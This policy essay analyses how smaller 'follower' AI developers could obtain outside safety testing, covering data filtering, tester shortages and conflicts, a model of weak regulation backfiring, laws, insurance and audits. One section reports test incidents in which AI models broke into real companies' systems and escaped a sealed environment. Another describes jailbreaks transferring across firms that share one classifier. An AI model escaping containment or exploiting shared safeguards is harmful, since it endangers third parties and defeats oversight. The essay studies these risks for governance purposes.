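Nobody has published a comparable test on a model near the frontier. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists several unknowns, including whether larger models need more extensive filtering and whether they can infer dangerous knowledge from harmless text. Model cards often leave out how much data the developer removed, so outsiders can't learn much from the companies that already filter.

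Filtering also hinders legitimate science, because vaccine researchers need some of the same knowledge as attackers. Maiwald and colleagues describe an experimental alternative in which developers train a model so that the dangerous knowledge is stored in a small part of its parameters. The developer could delete that part from the public version and keep the complete model for trusted users.

Filtering training data suits biology much better than cybersecurity. Dangerous biology is a fairly separate body of knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues' strictest filter removed only 8 to 9% of documents. Knowledge of hacking is much harder to separate from knowledge of programming.

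Much hacking ability also seems to come from later training. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, yet GLM-5.3 was much better at turning flaws into working attacks. Filtering the base model's training text would not have prevented that gain. Z.ai would have had to change the later training tasks to limit it.

An attacker can also supply much of what a filter removes. In a cyberattack, the most useful information is often the target's own code, which the attacker can paste into the prompt. The model can then write an exploit, run it and revise it within minutes if it fails. In biology, checking an answer can take weeks in a laboratory, so gaps in the model's knowledge are harder to fill by trial and error.

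## What would limit outside supply, and what would make followers use it?

A follower that wants an outside organisation to test its next model has to compete for a small number of specialists, and the leaders already take up much of their time. It has little reason to compete for them unless the law requires the test results or a customer or insurer asks for them.

### Too few testers and too little time

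In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers had only days to study a new model before release, down from weeks. Several testers often share a single connection to the model, and the developer limits how many requests they can make.

Suppose a tester wants to run 41 exploit tasks ten times each, with up to 300 messages per attempt. That could take 123,000 messages. If the developer allows 20 messages a minute and four testers share them equally, each gets five a minute, and the full test could take 17 days. In a five-day window, the tester might finish less than a third of it.

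A follower that publishes its weights could easily give testers more access. It could send them a copy a few weeks early, under a confidentiality agreement, and they could run the model on their own machines with no limit on requests. The follower would risk little, since it is about to publish the weights anyway. If testers have to wait for the public release, they get the same access too late to influence the release.

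Harder tests also cost more. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, built on serious software flaws that nobody has published. He would have to buy the flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Buying twenty for one test would cost $1 million to $2 million, or 1 to 2% of Z.ai's 2025 revenue. Ten developers sharing the test would each pay a tenth of that, which is a good argument for outside supply. But the test stops working if the flaws leak, and each extra customer makes a leak more likely.

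### Testers who depend on the companies they test

Most outside testing before release is voluntary. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers therefore have to stay on developers' "good side". He thinks this is why testing periods are short and access is limited.

Being paid by the developer also puts pressure on a testing firm to soften its reports. If a firm earns $3 million a year from one developer, and a harsh report would raise the chance of losing that contract by 20 percentage points, writing the report costs the firm an expected $600,000 a year. An honest firm may write it anyway, but a developer choosing between testers can avoid firms that write harsh reports.

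A small follower is a less important client, so a tester has less to lose by criticising it. But a tester can also have a conflict of interest if it works for the follower's rivals. Irregular, which found that GLM-5.3 refused none of its simulated attacks, works for all three leaders, and they compete with Z.ai. Its result agrees with what CAISI found in the previous model, so there is no sign that this work affected it, but Z.ai could reasonably prefer a tester without such clients.

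Brundage and colleagues suggest requiring auditors to disclose their financial ties, using standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and making people who move between a developer and an auditor wait before starting work. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. One possibility is a common fund that every developer pays into and that assigns the auditors.

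Developers can ban the accounts of researchers who test their closed models without permission, or sue them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends safe harbours, which are legal protections for people who test in good faith. These would help most with closed followers such as xAI, since anyone can already test a downloaded model in private.

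### One supplier's fault, four developers' breaches

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into real companies' systems during hacking tests that involved Irregular. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, points out that these incidents are separate from OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, in which the models escaped from a sealed test environment. The environments in Irregular's tests were not sealed.

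Irregular supplied the test environments, which had internet access when they should have had none. One fictional target also had the same name as a real website. The developers supplied the models and, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), had switched off safeguards to measure raw ability.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access. It writes that both companies could have checked the connections beforehand and reviewed the logs more thoroughly, and that it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. In September it was still unclear who was responsible for reviewing the test environments' network logs. Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress,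 had asked Anthropic, and Casar (2026) wrote that the company's reply did not address the question.

Anthropic published an account of its incidents on 30 July, and Google confirmed its own breaches seven weeks later, on 18 September. Irregular had notified the developers concerned in late July, according to Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026). Engadget reported in *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* that Google told the Wall Street Journal it hadn't thought the breaches warranted public disclosure because they did no harm.

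Irregular has since cut off internet access for all the models it tests, a person familiar with the matter told Semafor. Google also worked with Irregular to change the testing process. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models for several weeks and resumed them with new safeguards, Reuters reported on 31 August. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* adds that the company planned new rules for outside testers and was moving 150 product engineers to security work.

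Irregular's own account is harder for outsiders to judge. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that the firm gave no total number of incidents and said its audit was still under way. Irregular has promised a paper on best practice. AISI also had incidents in the same period, after it deliberately gave a Claude model internet access. It published the number and nature of the incidents and when it detected them, and committed to an independent review.

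A follower that buys tests can't leave all the checking to the supplier. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs to find its three incidents, which involved only six of those runs. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. Checking whether the test machines could reach the internet would have been much easier, but the follower still needs someone who knows to check. Few followers could move 150 engineers to security work after incidents like these.

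Sharing a supplier also makes developers' problems coincide. Suppose any supplier has a 10% chance of a serious fault in a given year.

| | Four separate suppliers | One shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of developers affected | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chance that nobody is affected | 66% | 90% |
| Chance that all four are affected | 0.01% | 10% |

Sharing a testing supplier doesn't raise the average number of developers affected by supplier failures, and it makes a year without any failures more likely. But when a shared supplier fails, testing may stop at the same time for every developer that uses it. A follower with rivals close behind might then release its model untested instead of waiting several weeks.

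Shared classifiers have a similar weakness. If ten followers use the same classifier, a jailbreak that gets past it at one company may work at the other nine, so the attacker can spread the effort of finding it over ten targets. An attacker can also download a free classifier and practise on it in private, without risking an account ban. Followers could reduce this risk by retraining the classifier on their own examples, though that brings back some of the cost they were trying to avoid.

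### When someone else has to make the product safe

Outside safeguards might also make a developer do less safety work itself. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a mathematical model to examine a closely related problem. The Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences has since published the study, according to PYMNTS's *Study Warns Weak AI Rules Can Make Technology Less Safe*.

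In the simplest version, a developer builds a general-purpose model and brings it to safety level b₀, at cost c₀b₀². A downstream firm then adapts the model for its own customers and raises the safety level to b₁, at cost c₁(b₁ − b₀)². Customers pay more for a safer product, so the finished product earns revenue of rb₁. The developer receives a share δ of this revenue and the firm receives the rest.

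With no regulation, each company adds safety until a little more would cost it as much as it brings in. The developer therefore chooses

b₀ = δr/(2c₀),

and the downstream firm adds

b₁ − b₀ = (1 − δ)r/(2c₁).

A regulator can set a minimum safety level for the developer's model, for the finished product, or for both. If the downstream company can't meet its minimum without a loss, it drops out and both companies earn nothing. The table shows a case where c₀, c₁ and r are all 1 and the companies share revenue equally.

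| Rule | Developer's safety level | Added by the firm | Final safety | Developer's profit | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Firm must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Firm must reach 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.50 and firm 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the second row, the rule makes the product less safe. The developer knows that the firm must reach 0.40, so it can spend nothing and still collect half the revenue. That earns the developer 0.20, slightly more than before. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 that applies only to the firm lowers safety.

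Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some weak rule of this kind backfires however the two companies split the revenue, as long as each gets a share. The range of harmful rules narrows as the downstream firm's share grows. They also simulated a developer with three downstream firms, where each company chooses both safety and performance. A safety minimum that applied only to the downstream firms made two of the three products less safe.

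The last row shows why companies might welcome a strong rule on both the developer and the firm. Each earns more than it would with no rule, and the product is twice as safe. They couldn't rely on a private agreement instead, because once the developer had done its part, the firm would gain by doing less than it had promised.

An open-weight follower and a business that hosts its model fit this set-up fairly well. The follower trains the model, and the host adds classifiers and account checks. The final safety level understates the danger, because someone who downloads the weights gets only the developer's safety work. When the firm has to reach a safety level of 0.60, the hosted product becomes safer, but the downloaded model's level falls from 0.25 to 0.05.

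The model also assumes that customers pay for safety, but few will pay extra for an AI system that refuses to help other people make weapons. If r is close to zero, the developer invests almost nothing and so has almost nothing to cut. A weak rule on hosts could therefore do more damage at Z.ai, whose refusal training is better than its Chinese rivals', than at a company that does no such training.

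The model also leaves out suppliers that sell safeguards for a fee. Such a supplier would mainly make safety cheaper to add later. If c₁ falls from 1 to 0.5 and there is no rule, the firm adds twice as much and final safety rises from 0.50 to 0.75. If a rule requires the firm to reach 0.70, the developer again stops investing, and final safety falls to 0.70. Cheaper supply therefore helps in this model, but it doesn't remove the developer's incentive to leave safety to others.

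Laufer writes in *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East) that the model explores one mechanism and doesn't show whether governments should use audits, taxes or liability. He doesn't claim to have measured the effect of any law. The practical lesson for followers is to be wary of rules that make hosts responsible for safety but place no requirements on the company that trained the AI model.

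### What four laws require

The EU and three American states have laws aimed at the developers of powerful models. At least three of these laws use the amount of computing used in training, measured in operations, to define which models they cover.

| Law | Developers covered | Main duties | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Those with models trained on more than 10²⁵ operations, whatever their revenue | Test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents | Expected under a voluntary code of practice, with exceptions |
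| California's SB 53 | Those with models trained on more than 10²⁶ operations. The main duties also require revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments, and report serious incidents | Optional, but the company must disclose how far it used outside testers |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Those with models trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours | Not required |
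| Illinois' SB 315 | The largest developers | Follow their own safety frameworks | A yearly outside audit, from 2028 |

Only the Illinois law makes developers hire an outside auditor. The EU's code of practice comes closest to that. Developers that sign it agree to have independent evaluators test their most capable models, unless they can show that a model is about as safe as one that has already had a full assessment. They can also skip outside testing if they search early and find nobody qualified, so a shortage of testers weakens the requirement.

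Companies don't have to sign the code, though they still have to comply with the Act. In 2025, the three leaders and Mistral signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signing is a poor guide to how much testing a company publishes, since Meta has published detailed tests and Mistral almost none.

Z.ai is clearly below the American revenue threshold of $500 million, which is almost five times its 2025 revenue. Meta and Alibaba are far above it, and xAI probably is too, because California counts affiliated companies' revenue and xAI belongs to the same group as the social network X. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Mistral don't publish accounts that would show whether they are above it.

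Computing thresholds can exempt even a rich follower if it trains its models efficiently. A common estimate of training compute is

6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters the model uses at a time and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for its V3 model of December 2024, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Newer models have probably used more.

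Bommasani and colleagues, who advised California before it passed SB 53, named DeepSeek's R1 as an example of a frontier model. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, so the law's computing threshold would probably have excluded it. The advisers called thresholds imperfect but necessary, and recommended that lawmakers be able to change what the threshold measures as well as its value.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, also identifies the opposite problem, that a fixed threshold covers more companies as computing gets cheaper and eventually includes small firms that can't afford to comply. He would regulate companies instead of models, which would avoid arguments over which version of a model counts. But a rule based on company size would still exempt Z.ai.

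Followers below the thresholds may end up close to the bad case in Laufer and colleagues' model. PYMNTS reports that American states have mostly regulated specific uses of AI, such as hiring, healthcare and insurance. A hospital that builds a tool on GLM-5.2 could therefore have legal duties while Z.ai has none. Those duties would probably concern errors and discrimination more than weapons, so they would give the hospital little reason to ask Z.ai about misuse.

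These laws are also hard to enforce abroad. California can fine a company with offices and customers in the state, but it has much less influence over a Chinese developer that posts its model weights online. To enforce its laws against such a developer, a country would need help from China's government or the companies that distribute the model.

### Buyers, hosts and insurers

Governments buy a lot of software and can set conditions on those purchases without passing a law. Brundage and colleagues recommend requiring independent audits in public contracts, with the strictest terms in areas such as health and defence. This would work best on followers that want government customers. A European requirement could matter a great deal to Mistral, for example, while an American one would have little effect on DeepSeek.

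Cloud companies could require something similar before they offer a follower's model. A condition set by a few large hosts would affect many business customers, and even a developer that gives its weights away wants people to find and use them. The condition should cover the developer's own work, such as an outside test before release, as well as the host's filters. Otherwise the developer could leave misuse prevention entirely to the host. Smaller hosts might ignore the condition, and it wouldn't stop anyone from running a private copy.

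The threat of lawsuits gives companies with fewer assets less reason to buy safeguards. Suppose outside safeguards cost $2 million a year and reduce the annual chance of a $1 billion claim from 1% to 0.5%. A company that could pay the whole claim saves an expected $5 million a year, so the safeguards are a good investment. A company with only $100 million to lose would go bankrupt before paying the rest. It saves an expected $500,000 a year, so it has no financial reason to buy them.

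Ball proposes that private bodies, authorised and supervised by the government, certify developers that meet a high standard of care. Joining would be voluntary, and certified developers would in return gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Several bodies could compete on cost and method, and the proposal includes safeguards against a race to set the lowest standard.

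This offer is most valuable to companies with a lot to lose, so it would probably attract Meta before Z.ai. It also suits closed models better, because Ball's list of precautions includes monitoring how people use a model, which he says is often infeasible when the weights are public. A certifying body would have to decide whether an open-weight developer could qualify, and on what evidence.

Compulsory insurance could deal with the bankruptcy problem. In the example above, an insurer covering the full $1 billion would charge at least $10 million a year without the safeguards and $5 million with them. Even the small company would then save $5 million by spending $2 million. But nobody has good data on how often AI misuse leads to claims, so premiums would be guesses. Brundage and colleagues say governments first need to settle insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies. They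 also want governments to require the AI companies they buy from to have explicit coverage.

When a small company's safeguards mainly benefit other people, the most direct way to get it to use outside help is to subsidize that help. Suppose ten followers each release three major models a year, and a thorough outside assessment costs $1 million, a price invented for this example. Testing every model would cost $30 million a year, not counting uplift trials. That is slightly more than the $27 million that technology companies put into ROOST's free safety tools. If a government paid the testers directly, they would also depend less on the companies they judge.

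A subsidized assessment doesn't oblige the developer to act on the results. Z.ai could accept a free assessment, learn that GLM-5.3's successor is dangerous and release the model anyway. A government could attach conditions, such as a promise to give testers the weights a month before release and to publish their findings. Some followers would refuse, which would show that cost was not the only reason they had done so little testing.

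### Audits for every developer within a year of the frontier

Brundage and colleagues propose regular independent audits of every developer whose systems are no more than a year behind the best. They define these developers by capability, so the audits would cover Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI regardless of their revenue or computing budget.

The audits would go further than the tests that outside suppliers run today. Auditors would use confidential records and interviews to examine a company's security, staffing and decisions as well as its models. They would report one of four levels of assurance. At the lowest, they would rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company, though nobody yet knows how to do this in practice.

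Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level, which they describe as the peak of current practice, for all these developers. For those closest to the frontier, they recommend the second, which involves more access to private information. Reaching the first level is a modest step for Anthropic or OpenAI but a very large one for DeepSeek or Mistral, which have published no dangerous-capability tests of their best models.

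The proposal would need to change for open-weight models. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to keep monitoring a system after release, because an audit's accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. But a developer can't fix copies that other people have already downloaded, so auditors who monitored them would mostly be recording damage. Auditors of an open-weight developer would have to concentrate on the weeks before release and on who has the authority to delay it.

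There also aren't enough auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation scheme and a non-profit body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that supervises the auditors of American public companies. In the Irregular incidents, such a body could have required the firm to report how many incidents there were and to warn every affected customer at once, so that the public didn't have to wait for each developer to decide what to disclose.

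### Would this protect the leaders from competition?

Critics suspect that safety demands are partly a way to hold back cheaper rivals. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* notes that in July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic warned American policymakers about powerful Chinese open models, which were undercutting the two companies on price. Max von Thun, director of Open Markets Institute Europe, believes many people at these companies are sincere about safety, but he warns against letting them "form a safety cartel". Kristy Loke, an AI governance researcher at King's College London, thinks the companies have both safety and commercial concerns, and finds the timing of their calls for a slowdown suspicious.

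The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that some smaller AI companies also say more regulation would make it harder for them to compete. A fixed cost would indeed take up a larger share of a smaller company's budget. If a law required every developer to run a $20 million safety programme, OpenAI could easily afford it, but a company of Z.ai's size might have to stop making advanced models.

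The danger could be real whatever the leaders' motives are. CAISI and AISI, which sell no models, both found that followers' safeguards did little to stop their hacking tests. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology at the University of Staffordshire, worries about open models that people have altered so that they don't refuse requests. She told Tom's Hardware that she doesn't really accept the argument that these versions help security researchers enough to justify the risk.

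A better reply to the critics is to design the rules so that they don't favour large companies. Public money could pay for the tests, and independent bodies could write the standards, which is close to what von Thun wants. He points to the EU AI Act as an alternative to letting companies decide which risks are acceptable, and he opposes closing Western markets to Chinese models altogether. The rules could also depend on a model's capabilities, so that a small company making an ordinary model would have no obligations.

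Independent bodies could also help with competition law. Ball notes that developers risk breaking antitrust rules if they share safety information directly, and that a third party would have to pass it between them. A shared warning service run by the leaders would invite suspicion that they were using it to manage their rivals. Followers would have more reason to trust a service run by an independent body that gave every developer the same warnings at the same time.

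So far, the burden has fallen mostly on the leaders. The American revenue thresholds exempt small companies from the main duties. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models, and the company temporarily withdrew them from everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. Fast Company Middle East reports that Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 a few weeks later and then published its weights for anyone to download.
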